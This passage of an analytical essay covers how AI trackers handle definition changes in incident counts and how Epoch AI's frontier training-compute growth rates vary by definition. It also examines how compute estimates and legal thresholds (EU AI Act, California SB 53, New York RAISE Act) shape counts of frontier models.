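A second overlap makes the joined series more accurate but still misses much of the jump in the last year. No formula can recover a sudden change between two overlaps, so the most useful years to recount are those when the mix of cases was changing fastest.

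### Recalculating the old records

The UN Statistics Division says that building estimates up again from the source data usually gives the most robust results. For an incident database, this means reading the old files under the new rules:

*Recalculated count = accepted records that still qualify + rejected candidates that now qualify*

A database that keeps only accepted cases can measure the effect of narrowing its definition but not of widening it, because the second term contains the whole effect of a widening. The 30 extra cases from 2023 were never in the invented database. If the editors discarded the cases they rejected, recalculating 2023 under the wider definition still gives 100, the series becomes 100, 195, 234, and growth in 2024 looks like 95%. The double coding of death certificates worked because every death had a certificate, whatever its cause.

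Editors could search the 2023 news again, but with today's search tools and some dead links in the archive, they would probably find a different share of events than they did at the time.

The best-known recalculation of this kind is for US inflation. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *R-CPI-U-RS Homepage* describes a retroactive version of the consumer price index, which applies current methods to every year since 1978 where possible. Researchers had asked for it because the bureau improves its methods but doesn't revise the published index. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' year-by-year comparison for 1978 to 1998 shows how uneven the differences are:

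| Inflation | 1979 | 1982 | 1983–1998 |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 13.3% | 3.8% | – |
| Recalculated | 10.7% | 5.0% | – |
| Difference, in percentage points | +2.6 | −1.2 | +0.1 to +0.6 |

Many of the large early gaps come from housing, because the bureau did not start measuring homeowners' costs by equivalent rents until 1983. Subtracting the average gap after 1982, about 0.3 points, from the earlier years would have been far off for 1979 and adjusted 1982 in the wrong direction. Over all 21 years, prices rose by about 163% as published and 141% as recalculated.

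Even this series is partly an extrapolation. The Bureau of Labor Statistics warns that most of the adjustments come from research on short periods, and that it left out some improvements because it couldn't estimate their effect in past years.

### Chain-linking

Some trackers change their rules a little every year, and the AI Incident Database, with its "growing rule set", may be one of them. For these, recounting all of history after each change would be a lot of work. Chain-linking needs only one recount a year. Each year's growth compares two neighbouring years under the same rules, and the growth factors are then multiplied:

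*Growth from year 0 to year n = (growth from 0 to 1) × (growth from 1 to 2) × … × (growth from n − 1 to n)*

In the invented database, the two links are 1.3 under the old rules and 1.2 under the new ones, which multiply to give two-year growth of 56%. Constant scaling gives the same answer when the rules change only once, and this method has the same weakness. The recount of 2023 gives growth of 80%.

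The IMF recommends annual chain-linking for measures of economic output, where the prices used as weights change over time. It advises against recalculating output for the distant past with new weights, because today's prices don't describe the economy of decades ago. The same question arises when the benchmarks in a capability index change.

A chain can also drift. The IMF gives an example in which prices and quantities change for three quarters and then return exactly to where they started. An index with fixed weights goes back to 100, while chained versions end at 86.0, 114.3 or 151.9 depending on the formula. Chained counts can drift too. Suppose there are 100 accidents and 100 deepfakes in the first year, 200 accidents and 100 deepfakes in the second, and 100 of each again in the third. If the database counts only accidents for the first link and both kinds for the second, the links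 are 2 (200/100) and 0.67 (200/300). The chain shows a 33% rise even though the counts ended where they began. Every few years, a tracker can check for drift by recounting an early year under the latest rules and comparing the result with the chain.

### One long series or a marked break

People who use data generally want one long series. The UN Statistics Division mentions a rule of thumb of 20 to 40 years of quarterly data for modelling an economy, and warns that if an agency provides too little, researchers will join the series themselves and several versions of history will circulate. The IMF tells compilers not to leave adjustments to users, who know less about the data. This argument seems strong for AI trackers, because a journalist with two incident counts will compare them regardless of any footnote, and will probably join them end to end without adjustment.

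The case for a marked break is that a joined series looks like a measurement but is partly a guess. The UN Statistics Division also worries about agencies that revise distant years mechanically, change the size of past booms and recessions, and then have no economic explanation for the change. Users may lose confidence in the whole dataset. Eurostat's *ESS Quality and performance Indicators* (2014), the EU statistical office's guidance for the European Statistical System, which it forms with national agencies, measures the cost of a break as the length of the comparable series:

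*Length = last period − first comparable period + 1*

The new series in the invented database has a length of 2. A tracker that changed its rules every year without linking would always have a length of 1, and so would show no trend. But Eurostat sets no target for the indicator, because there can be good reasons to change a definition, such as when the world changes and new concepts are needed.

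The US approach to inflation data looks like the best compromise. It leaves the official series as published and provides a separate, labelled one for people who need consistency. Maintaining both takes more work, but that work is more manageable for an incident database with a few hundred new records a year than for a price index.

Whichever series a tracker leads with, the break should be visible in the data. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS) puts a "B" on its charts at each break, and hovering over it shows details such as the value before the break. A reader who has both values for the same period can calculate their ratio. BIS's *Breaks in series* (2017) also lists breaks in its banking statistics by quarter, country, cause and size. One entry for the third quarter of 2014 attributes a $31.0 billion fall in France's international claims to changes in methods or data sources.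 Greece's statistical authority, ELSTAT, has a template for quality reports that requires the date of each break, the reason for it and how the agency treated it.

### When to join, run both or stop

Eurostat treats one year classified under both definitions as the minimum for backcasting (extending a new series into the past). For a growing field like AI, two years are a safer minimum. How much a change in the ratio between those years matters depends on the growth being reported. If the ratio went from 1.48 to 1.50 in a year, a splice would understate growth by a little over 1%, which matters little next to a 30% rise. In the invented database, the ratio went from 1.3 to 1.5, an error of 15%, so the spliced growth rate needs a warning if it is published.

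The two definitions also have to describe roughly the same thing. It is reasonable to scale up a count of harmful incidents to allow for ones that editors missed, but not to include hazards that haven't harmed anyone, because there is no reason for the number of hazards to have risen and fallen with the number of incidents in the past. A database that adds hazards should start a new series for them and keep the old count going.

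Running both definitions side by side is the right choice when the ratio is moving or still unknown, or when each definition has its own users, but it should have an end date. The EU is doing this now for its list of economic activities. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/1840* (2024) requires member states to report annual business statistics for 2025 under both the old and new versions, and short-term statistics under both for 2025 to 2027. For some data on global value chains, they must also supply figures for 2021 to 2023 under the new version by September 2029. Parallel series can reveal confidential information, a risk Eurostat covers in its manual on backcasting. If two tables differ by a single case, a reader may be able to identify that case. This hardly matters for a database built from news stories, but it could for a regulator that receives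 confidential reports.

A tracker can stop the old series once users have had notice and the overlap is long enough to show how the ratio between the old and new series varies. It may have to stop sooner if the editors who knew the old rules have left, because new staff would apply them differently and the old series would drift. The published figures should stay online either way.

### What trackers have to keep

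All of these methods need dated snapshots, raw records and a change log. The snapshots matter because databases add cases to past years. Suppose the invented database had 130 cases for 2024 in its January 2025 snapshot, and late additions under the old rules raised this to 143 by January 2026. An analyst who divides the January 2026 count under the new rules, 195, by 130 gets a ratio of 1.5. The correct ratio is 195 ÷ 143, or 1.36. Both counts have to come from the same date, or the analyst will mistake late reporting for the effect of a wider definition.

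Raw records are the articles and reports, saved as text because links stop working, along with the candidates that editors rejected and their reasons. The UN Statistics Division includes archiving all historical data, even unpublished detail, in the first step of any backcasting project. If software sorts the articles, the tracker should keep the exact version and settings, because rerunning old articles through a newer program changes the method.

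Analysts can use the change log to find breaks in a series. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *R-CPI-U-RS changes over time* lists improvements to the price index since 1978, with the year of each and how the retroactive series handles it. An AI tracker could similarly record the date of each change, the old and new wording, the reason and the number of records affected. Epoch AI's 2025 entry recorded only that it had "clarified" its frontier criterion, which would have been enough to date a break but not to measure its size.

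## The growth of frontier training compute under different definitions

Epoch AI measured the effect of an earlier change to its frontier criterion when it updated its study of training compute in 2024. It applied both the old and new definitions of a frontier model to the new data, and found that training compute grew 3.7-fold a year under the old definition and 5.3-fold under the new one. This resembles the double coding of death certificates, but it produces two growth rates instead of a ratio between two counts. The data end two and a half years ago, so the rates describe past growth. Epoch also repeated the calculation for many other groups of models, and readers can use those results to work out which choices change the growth rate and which hardly matter.

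### From a list of models to a growth rate

The 2024 study starts from notable models, which can qualify through 1,000 citations or historical importance. Epoch had compute estimates for 333 such models released since 2010, compared with 98 in its 2022 study.

According to Epoch AI's *Inclusion*, a page of the database's documentation, a model now also qualifies as notable if it cost more than $1 million in 2023 dollars to train, or 1% of the cost of the most expensive model so far, whichever is greater. Staff can add others they consider equally notable. Cost depends heavily on compute, and few models cost a million dollars to train in 2012, so the cost criterion mostly adds large recent models. It probably makes the trend for notable models a little steeper.

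The growth rate comes from the slope, *b*, of Epoch's straight-line fit:

*log₁₀(training compute) = a + b × (release date in years)*

*Annual growth factor = 10^b*

The points are widely scattered around this line. On 28 January 2020, Google published Meena, a chatbot that took 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP to train. Eleven days later, researchers at Carleton University published TaLK Convolution, a language model trained with about 4,000 times less compute. In Epoch AI's later fit to 428 notable models, release date accounts for only 60% of the variation in log compute. Because of this scatter, a definition that includes only the highest-compute models of each period can easily give a different slope from one that also includes some mid-range models.

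Epoch also gives a 90% confidence interval for each rate in the 2024 study. It calculates these intervals by bootstrapping, which means drawing a new sample of models at random from the original one, allowing repeats, and fitting the line again, 1,000 times. The intervals account for chance in which models are in the data, but not for uncertainty about the definition or the compute estimates.

### The old and new definitions of the frontier

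Epoch's old definition counted a model as frontier if its log compute was more than 0.76 standard deviations above the mean for models released in a two-year window. Epoch chose 0.76 because the result matched its researchers' intuition about which models belonged. If log compute followed a normal distribution, the rule would select about the top 22% of models.

The weakness is that small models affect the cutoff. Suppose a window contains 40 models whose log compute has a mean of 23 and a standard deviation of 1. The cutoff is then 10^23.76, or about 5.8 × 10^23 FLOP. If Epoch's staff then find 20 small academic models from the same two years, with a mean of 20 and the same standard deviation, the mean for all 60 falls to 22, the standard deviation rises to 1.73, and the cutoff drops to about 2.1 × 10^23 FLOP. Models between the two cutoffs now count as frontier, although nobody has trained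 a new model.

Since Epoch's collection of compute estimates more than tripled between the two studies, something like this may explain why the old rule gives slower growth. Epoch says it switched because the new definition is simpler, less sensitive to outliers and low-compute models, and closer to what people intuitively mean by the frontier. In 2022 it had tested the old rule with thresholds other than 0.76, but that doesn't show what a different kind of rule would give.

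Small models can't affect the new top-ten rule, but closely related ones can. In 2022 Google trained PaLM, a large language model, and then built Minerva, U-PaLM and Flan-PaLM by training it further. Epoch includes a base model's compute in the total for any model built on it, so these four hold four of the top ten places in its table of notable models in early 2023. Meta released LLaMA-65B that February, trained with 5.5 × 10^23 FLOP. It ranked eleventh, just behind DeepMind's Chinchilla at 5.8 × 10^23, but would have ranked eighth if the four PaLM models were counted as one.

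These are the main results from 2024, with the implied doubling times and three-year growth:

| Models and period | Growth per year (90% interval) | Doubling time | Growth over three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier, old definition, 2010 to May 2024 | 3.7 (3.4–4.0) | 6.4 months | 51-fold |
| Frontier, top ten, 2010 to May 2024 | 5.3 (4.9–5.7) | 5.0 months | 149-fold |
| All notable, 2010 to May 2024 | 4.1 (3.7–4.6) | 5.9 months | 69-fold |
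| Notable language models, June 2017 to May 2024 | 9.5 (7.4–12.2) | 3.7 months | 857-fold |
| Top ten language models, mid-2020 to May 2024 | 5.0 (3.1–7.3) | 5.2 months | 125-fold |
| OpenAI's flagship GPT models | 10.9 (4.0–62.6) | 3.5 months | about 1,300-fold |

The intervals for the two frontier definitions don't overlap, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. A forecast that compute would grow 51-fold in three years would be too low by a factor of almost three if compute grew 149-fold.

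### Why language models appear to grow twice as fast

The highest rates in the table come from narrower groups of models. Epoch attributes the 9.5-fold annual rate to language models starting small and catching up with the rest of the field. It also fitted a trend to the ten largest language models at each date, allowing one change in slope. In the best fit, the slope changed around June 2020, close to the release of GPT-3, and growth afterward was about 5-fold a year. A fit that also allowed a jump in level at that point gave 6.7-fold, so the slowdown is clearer than the exact rate afterward.

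The start date also affects measured growth. Epoch begins in June 2017 because it had only 21 compute estimates for earlier language models, and because Google introduced the Transformer that month, the design behind nearly all current language models. That start date excludes GNMT, Google's translation system from September 2016, which took 6.6 × 10^21 FLOP to train. No language model in Epoch's current table exceeded that until July 2019. Training compute grew about 3.5-fold a year from GNMT to GPT-4, but about 13-fold a year from the original Transformer to GPT-4. Comparing two endpoints is much cruder than fitting a line, but a robust trend shouldn't change this much when the start moves by nine months.

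The growth figure for GPT models is the least reliable, since it rests on five models, and Epoch calls it "incredibly noisy". A trend line through Epoch's current compute figures for GPT-1, GPT-2, GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gives growth of about 11.8-fold a year, close to the published 10.9-fold. Without GPT-1, it gives 6.8-fold. Compute for a larger set of OpenAI's top models grew 5.3-fold a year, which is a better guide to the company's overall trend.

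### Changing N, the break and the outliers

The number ten in the new definition is arbitrary, so Epoch also tried every value from five to twenty. Growth stayed between 5.15-fold and 5.44-fold, which is good evidence that the exact number doesn't matter. But the test covers only one family of definitions and doesn't include the old definition, which gave 3.7-fold growth.

Researcher Andrew Lohn's 2023 analysis of Epoch's data used another rule. According to Epoch AI, Lohn counted models within 10% of the compute of the previous record holder and found that growth slowed after about 2017. Under that rule, one unusually large model can exclude all others. GNMT held the record from September 2016, and on Epoch's current figures no model came within 10% of it until Facebook released an image model in May 2018. A top-ten rule would have kept adding models throughout those 19 months. Lohn's rule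 has the advantage of staying close to the largest run, which may be what a reader means by the frontier.

Epoch found the slowdown too. For the top ten, it compared a single straight line with two alternatives, one in which the slope changes at some date and one in which the level may also jump. It used the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), a score that is lower for a closer fit and higher for extra parameters, so lower is better. Both alternatives had lower scores than the straight line in every bootstrap sample.

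The size of the slowdown depended on two models, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go-playing systems from 2017. DeepMind spent most of their training compute on simulating games to generate data, and Epoch considered them untypical of machine learning. It left them out of its preferred estimate, but reported both versions:

| Shape of the trend | Recent growth with the AlphaGo models | Recent growth without them |
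|---|---|---|
| One straight line from 2010 | 5.3 | 5.3 |
| Slope changes once | 3.3 | 4.2 |
| Slope changes and level jumps | 4.4 | 4.8 |

The AlphaGo models hardly affect a straight line fitted to the whole period. They lower the estimate of recent growth when the trend lines before and after the 2018 break have to meet. The models used a lot of training compute just before the break, so the later line starts higher and rises more slowly.

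Epoch describes the choice of whether to include the two AlphaGo models as one between growth rates of 4.2 and 3.3. The difference is much smaller if an analyst uses the version of the trend with the better BIC each time. With the models included, the version with a jump has the better BIC (195 against 201) and gives 4.4. Without them, the version with no jump is slightly better (201.5 against 203.2) and gives 4.2. The rate is 3.3 only if the models are included and the line has to be continuous.

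Epoch AI's AlphaGo figures have changed since the 2024 analysis. It now lists AlphaGo Zero at 6.5 × 10^20 FLOP and AlphaGo Master at 3.4 × 10^20, both well below GNMT from the year before. On these numbers, they would have ranked fifth and tenth, respectively, when they came out, so they would still count as frontier models but not as outliers. Epoch may have stopped counting the simulated games or corrected the estimates in some other way. Rerunning the 2024 analysis today would give different results even with the same definition.

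### Does four- to fivefold growth hold across definitions?

Epoch recommended summarising the growth in training compute as 4- to 5-fold a year, because notable models, recent frontier models, leading language models and the top models of large companies all gave rates in or near that range. The rates for OpenAI and Google DeepMind were 5.3-fold and 4.9-fold a year.

Of the eight growth rates in Epoch's summary, four are between 4 and 5, two are 5.3, Meta's is 7.1, and the rate for language models overall is 9.5. Every interval except the one for language models overall overlaps the range of 4 to 5, but some are so wide that the overlap means little. OpenAI's, for example, runs from 2.5 to 10.2. The eight rates are also based on many of the same models. GPT-4 is in the notable set, the frontier set, both language sets and OpenAI's set. Agreement among the rates is therefore weaker evidence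 than it would be if they were eight separate measurements.

Epoch's other argument was a retrodiction. It started from GPT-3 in May 2020, applied growth of 4-fold and 5-fold a year, and checked whether the results matched its estimates for GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, the largest models it knew of in 2024. They did. But the rates from the old and new frontier definitions, which both lie outside the range, do about as well when the same calculation uses Epoch's current figure for GPT-3:

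| Growth per year from GPT-3 | GPT-4, March 2023 (10^25 FLOP) | Gemini Ultra, December 2023 (10^25 FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 3.7-fold | 1.2 | 3.1 |
| 4-fold | 1.5 | 4.1 |
| 5-fold | 2.8 | 9.0 |
| 5.3-fold | 3.3 | 11.1 |
| Epoch's estimate | 2.1 | 5.0 |

The retrodiction also depends on its starting point. Record training compute grew 4.5-fold a year from GPT-3 to GPT-4, but 5.4-fold a year if the count starts four months earlier, with Meena. So the test rules out growth of about 2-fold or 10-fold a year, but can't distinguish 3.7-fold from 5.3-fold.

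Better support for the range of 4 to 5 comes from another Epoch AI fit, which covers only the largest models since 2018. In that fit, training compute grew 4.2-fold a year, with an 80% interval from 3.7 to 4.6. The estimate was similar for the top five, ten or fifteen models, and for start dates from 2017 to 2019. The range therefore seems to describe growth among the largest models after about 2018 fairly well. It is too low for the top ten since 2010, because growth was faster before the slowdown, and too high for the old definition.

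The difference between 4-fold and 5-fold annual growth compounds. Over ten years, 4-fold growth multiplies compute by about a million and 5-fold growth by about ten million.

Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that training compute for all notable models was growing 4.1-fold a year. It has since published two higher figures on the same page, 4.4 in a headline and 4.7 in the results table. New models, revised estimates and the added cost criterion could each explain part of the increase. Nobody has run the 2024 criteria on the current data, so the separate effects of these changes are unknown.

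### Epoch's current figure, and the switch from ten to five

As of November 2026, Epoch AI estimates that training compute for the five largest language models has grown 5-fold a year since 2020. A separate summary of its findings gives a 90% interval of 4 to 6. The 2024 figure of 5.3 instead describes the ten largest models of any kind since 2010. The closest match among the 2024 results is the rate for leading language models after mid-2020, which was also about 5.0. On that comparison, growth has not changed much.

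The current figure of 5-fold growth a year may describe 2020 to 2025 better than it describes 2026. Epoch puts total growth since 2020 at about 10,000-fold, which at that rate would take 5.7 years, from the start of 2020 to the autumn of 2025. Epoch's summary links to data from July 2026 but still lists xAI's Grok 4, from July 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. At 5-fold a year, the record would have reached 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP by July 2026. A developer may have trained such a model without publishing enough for anyone to estimate its compute, or growth in the largest training runs may have slowed.

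Epoch AI has also changed its general definition of a frontier model. In September 2025 *Data on AI Models*, the main page of its dataset, defined frontier models as the top ten at release. The page still used the top ten in July 2026, but by November it used the top five. The 2024 tests found that such a change makes almost no difference to growth.

The choice of definition affects the level of compute more than its growth rate. Just before GPT-4 came out, the fifth-largest model in Epoch AI's table of notable models had used about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, 4.3 times as much as the tenth-largest, which had used about 5.8 × 10^23. Someone who compared the minimum for a frontier model on Epoch's old and new pages would see a jump equal to about 11 months of growth, caused entirely by the change in definition. Epoch uses a third definition to compare China with other countries, the top ten models within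 each region, so a Chinese model can count as frontier without being in the worldwide top ten.

### When the compute figures are estimates

All of these definitions rank models by compute, and developers often keep that number secret. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, another page of the documentation, describes three ways to fill the gap. Staff can multiply the time that the chips ran by their speed, as in the ImageGPT example. If they know the model's size and the amount of training text, they can count operations:

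*Training compute ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens × passes through the data*

Training a language model takes about six floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter for each token, which is a word or part of a word. About two of these process the token and about four are for learning from it. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and OpenAI trained it on about 300 billion tokens, which gives 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP.

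If a model's size and training hardware are both unknown, Epoch can estimate its training compute from its benchmark scores. It fits curves that relate scores to compute for models whose compute it knows, then reads off the compute typical for the new model's scores. This assumes that the developer trains about as efficiently as the others. A company with better methods gets higher scores from the same compute, so Epoch's estimate for its model is too high.

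Errors of this kind can change which models count as frontier. Epoch lists Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in June 2024, at 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP, the third-highest figure in its table at the time of release. If the true figure were a third of that, the model would rank eleventh and drop out of the top ten. Epoch allows for a threefold error even in the estimates it grades as most confident. The uncertainty is far greater for GPT-4. Epoch's estimate depends on second-hand reports about the hardware and the length of training, and its 90% range runs from about 7 × 10^23 to 6.5 × 10^26 FLOP.

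Some recent estimates may be too high. In December 2026 Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that outsiders generally overestimate the compute used to train Claude models, and that most of that year's models took less than 10^26 FLOP (IT之家, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026). McCandlish also thinks Anthropic trains more efficiently than its competitors. If so, estimates based on test scores would be too high. Epoch doesn't always overestimate, though. It lists Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP, and Anthropic told the writer Ethan Mollick in March 2025 that it was not a 10^26 FLOP model (quoted in Willison 2025).

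*backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, shows how these errors can arise. One commenter, Vladimir Nesov, had guessed that Anthropic first trained its Claude Opus 4 series with 3 × 10^26 FLOP, assuming 8-bit arithmetic and the chip time of about 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips. After Anthropic's statement, Nesov switched to 16-bit arithmetic, which runs at half the speed on those chips, and to 25,000 chips. Together, these changes cut the estimate by a factor of four.

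The effect on the trend depends on how many models have the same error. If every estimate were three times too high, the line would move up but its slope would stay the same. If only the estimates from the last year of a seven-year series were three times too high, a measured growth rate of 5-fold would correspond to a true rate of about 4.5-fold. If the error affected only a fifth of that year's models, the true rate would be about 4.9-fold. Anthropic's disclosure is therefore unlikely to change the growth rate much unless the estimates for other developers' models are also too high.

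Ranking models by estimated compute also introduces a bias, because overestimated models are more likely to make the top five and underestimated ones are more likely to miss it. If 20 models had exactly the same true compute and the estimates had a 90% error range of threefold in either direction, the five that appeared largest would look about 2.3 times bigger than they are. With a tenfold range, they would look about 5.5 times bigger. Real models differ in size, so the real bias is smaller, but it grows as developers disclose less. The growing bias would add some growth to the frontier series even if the estimates were right on average, which Epoch AI assumes when it fits its trends.

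Even a perfectly reported total depends on what counts as one operation. Epoch AI counts every floating-point operation equally, whether it uses 8, 16 or 32 bits, so it can compare models whose developers don't report the format. But a developer who switches from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic can then double the FLOP count without using any more chip time. In 2025 Epoch AI credited lower-precision formats with an eightfold improvement in efficiency over about ten years, or 23% a year. A tracker that adjusted for precision would probably report growth closer to 4-fold than 5-fold a year.

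## Counting models above a legal compute threshold

Legislators set a threshold for the number of operations used to train a model, then impose duties on models above it or on the companies that train them. Several forecasts use the number of models above the threshold as a measure of how many powerful systems exist. The resulting trend depends mostly on whether and how the threshold changes as the largest training runs keep growing.

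### The definitions in law

The EU AI Act's category of general-purpose models with systemic risk is formally defined by capabilities. Article 51 presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities" if its developer used more than 10^25 FLOP to train it. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold, using criteria such as benchmark results and the number of business users in the EU. As Kumar and Manning point out, the Commission can also change the threshold. The EU's official list could therefore grow or shrink in a year when nobody trained a large model.

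Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies another developer's model becomes the provider of a new model if the modification takes more than a third of the compute used for the original. If the original took 3 × 10^25 FLOP, the cutoff is 10^25. A company that can't find out or estimate the original total uses a third of the legal threshold instead, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk. In this example, a company that used 5 × 10^24 FLOP to modify the model would become a provider if it couldn't find out or estimate the original total, but not if the developer had published it.

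California's law, SB 53, has a threshold ten times higher. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* quotes the law's definition of a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, including any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning by the developer. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained such a model or started to. Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, including affiliates' revenue, are large frontier developers and have more duties. Developers that meet only the compute test have to publish a high-level transparency report, according to an analysis for the California Assembly.

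The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in 2025 defined frontier models by both 10^26 operations and more than $100 million in compute costs. It also included cheaper models made by distillation (training a small model on a large one's outputs) if they cost more than $5 million. The version agreed with the governor follows California's approach instead, with 10^26 operations and a $500 million revenue test. Illinois has also enacted a frontier model law, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with the other two.

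California may soon lower its compute threshold. Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1 on 7 December 2026, and *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises the bill as a tougher SB 53 with a threshold of 10^25. The bill follows a state review that recommended baseline standards for all AI companies, according to *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026). Anthropic's draft federal bill, which the company shared with some congressional offices, also uses 10^25.

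### Why counts above a fixed threshold accelerate

Here is an invented industry that releases 20 models a year. Their training compute is spread evenly, on a log scale, over the three orders of magnitude below the largest run. The largest run starts at 10^26 FLOP and grows fourfold a year. Each order of magnitude therefore contains 20 ÷ 3, or about 6.7, of the year's models, and the number above a threshold *T* is:

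*Models above T in a year = 6.7 × log₁₀(largest run ÷ T), up to a maximum of 20*

| Year | New models above 10^25 | New models above 10^26 | New models within a factor of ten of the largest run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.7 | 0 | 6.7 |
| 1 | 10.7 | 4.0 | 6.7 |
| 2 | 14.7 | 8.0 | 6.7 |
| 3 | 18.7 | 12.0 | 6.7 |

The industry produces the same number of models every year, and the same number close to the frontier. But the compute used by the largest run grows by 0.6 orders of magnitude a year, so the number of new models above a fixed threshold rises by about four each year. Most people quote the running total, which accelerates. For 10^25, it is 6.7, 17.4, 32.1 and 50.7 models in successive years. The acceleration ends once every new model exceeds the threshold, which happens in year 4 for 10^25, and the total then grows by 20 a year.

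If the number of releases also grows by 18% a year, the yearly count above 10^25 rises from 6.7 to 12.6 and then 20.5, while the count near the frontier rises from 6.7 to 7.9 and then 9.3. A relative threshold removes the growth that comes from the frontier moving away from a fixed threshold, but not the growth that comes from more companies training more models.

The number of models above a compute threshold depends much more on where the threshold is set than on which growth rate from the previous section is used. If compute grew 5.3-fold a year instead of 3.7-fold, the count above 10^25 in year 2 would be 16.3 instead of 14.2.

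### Two projections from 2025

Kumar and Manning forecast these counts for real laws. They project how much compute will go into training AI models, then divide it among models of different sizes in roughly the proportions seen in recent years. By the end of 2028, they expect 103 to 306 models above the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP and 45 to 148 above 10^26 FLOP (90% intervals). In their forecast, each year adds more models than the last, as in the invented industry. If the threshold instead includes every model within a factor of ten of the largest run so far, the median forecast is 14 to 16 models a year from 2025 to 2028, with hardly any trend.

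The method's main limit is that it assumes companies will keep dividing compute among models as they have so far. A company adds one model to the count if it uses its compute for one giant run, but may add ten if it splits the same compute across ten medium runs. The intervals are also wide, with upper ends about three times the lower ones.

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) starts from the largest training run instead. Its authors project spending on that run, how much compute a dollar buys and how long the run lasts, which together give its size. They then assume that other models will be spread out below it roughly as models were from 2010 to 2024, adjust for how many developers are likely to be near the frontier, and draw a projected number of models from that distribution. The three scenarios are:

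| Scenario | Cost of largest cluster in 2030 | Notable models released in 2030 | Of which within a factor of ten of the largest run | Total above 10^26, start of 2027 | Total above 10^26, 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | $30 billion | 68 | 3 | about 10 | 61 |
| Median | $200 billion | 162 | 11 | about 30 | 235 |
| Aggressive | $1 trillion | 310 | 56 | about 80 | 528 |

In the conservative row, investment stalls and only three models a year, the historical median, come close to the largest run. The total number of models above 10^26 still rises sixfold in three years. Someone who saw only that total would probably conclude that the number of models near the frontier was growing.

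Part of the gap between scenarios comes from how Epoch interprets its past data. The number of notable models a year has fallen slightly since 2021. The aggressive scenario assumes the whole fall is due to models that exist but haven't reached the database yet, and extrapolates the 25% annual growth from before 2021. The conservative scenario adds only three or four models to the yearly count each year. This judgement about coverage leads to projections for 2030 of 310 notable models a year in the aggressive scenario and 68 in the conservative one.

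The two projections agree fairly well. Interpolating between Epoch's dates at a constant growth rate gives about 120 models above 10^26 at the end of 2028 in the median scenario, well inside Kumar and Manning's range. The conservative scenario gives about 33 and the aggressive scenario about 280. Both projections assume that past patterns in the spread of compute will continue, so their agreement is weaker support than agreement between independent forecasts would be.

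The projections are harder to check against what happened, because most developers don't publish their compute and nobody outside the companies can count the models properly. In April 2025, Kumar and Manning counted about 30 models above 10^25 and two above 10^26. For Epoch's median projection to come true, developers would have needed to train about 28 more models above 10^26 in the 20 months to January 2027. That now looks high, for reasons that Anthropic's disclosure makes clearer below.

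Counts at a lower threshold are easier to compare. Epoch counted at least 324 models that were probably above 10^23 FLOP in May 2025, and by November 2026 it listed 521 that were or might be above that level. If the two counts are comparable, the total grew by about 37% a year. That is much slower than the median projection for 10^26, in which the count nearly doubles each year. The difference is consistent with the invented industry, where running totals grow fastest just after the largest run passes a threshold.

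### What counts as one model

All these totals also depend on what counts as a single model. Epoch AI counts new training runs. DeepSeek made its reasoning model R1 by training its earlier model V3 further, so Epoch counts V3 and R1 as one model. This excludes a potentially large number of hard-to-track variants, though Epoch accepts that some of them could matter in their own right and that some laws may count each one separately.

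Suppose a company trains one base model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP and releases five versions of it, each with a little extra training. Epoch's method counts this as one model. California's definition adds the compute from the original run to the compute from any later modification by the developer, so on a plain reading all five versions are frontier models. If the company had released two versions the year before, the legal count would have risen by 150% without another large training run.

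The number of frontier developers would not change, because California's definition of a developer depends on the compute that the company used. The definition also excludes a startup that makes small adjustments to another company's very large model. How companies release models therefore affects a count of companies less than a count of models.

Counts also depend on which models a dataset covers. Of the 324 models probably above 10^23 FLOP in May 2025, only 156 met Epoch's criteria for notable models. Epoch warns that for a threshold this far below the frontier, the number of published models could easily be four times its projection. It found undercounting to be less of a problem near the frontier, because the largest models tend to attract attention.

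The threshold of 10^26 operations was close to the frontier in 2025, but the frontier could be a thousand times higher by the early 2030s. Many models just above the threshold would then be too ordinary to count as notable. Projections that count only notable models would therefore miss a growing number of the models that a regulator has to deal with, and the projected trend would rise too slowly.

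Some notable models are also missing because their compute is unknown. For 2023, Epoch had compute figures for only 44 of 70 notable base models. Including the others would have raised its 2030 projection from 140 to 155 models a year, a small change compared with the gap between scenarios. This adjustment doesn't account for possible errors in the existing compute estimates.

### Capable models below the threshold

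Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. Kaplan (2026) adds in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, an article on Anthropic's site, that some of these models advanced the frontier and that many took considerably less than that. According to a post in the LessWrong discussion started by backslashN, McCandlish confirmed that the figure includes the later stages of training.

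Here a fixed threshold missed models that were among the best in the world, though forecasters usually worry that such thresholds will include too many. According to IT之家, McCandlish thinks compute tracks the advance of the frontier less closely than people expect, because so much recent progress came from better algorithms. McCandlish cites an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, as an example of what a threshold of 10^26 can miss.

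Anthropic may still be a frontier developer under SB 53, since one model trained with more than 10^26 operations is enough. Vladimir Nesov, the LessWrong commenter cited in the previous section, thinks Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, probably took more than that to train. California and New York don't count the models between 10^25 and 10^26 as frontier models, but the EU presumes that they pose systemic risk.

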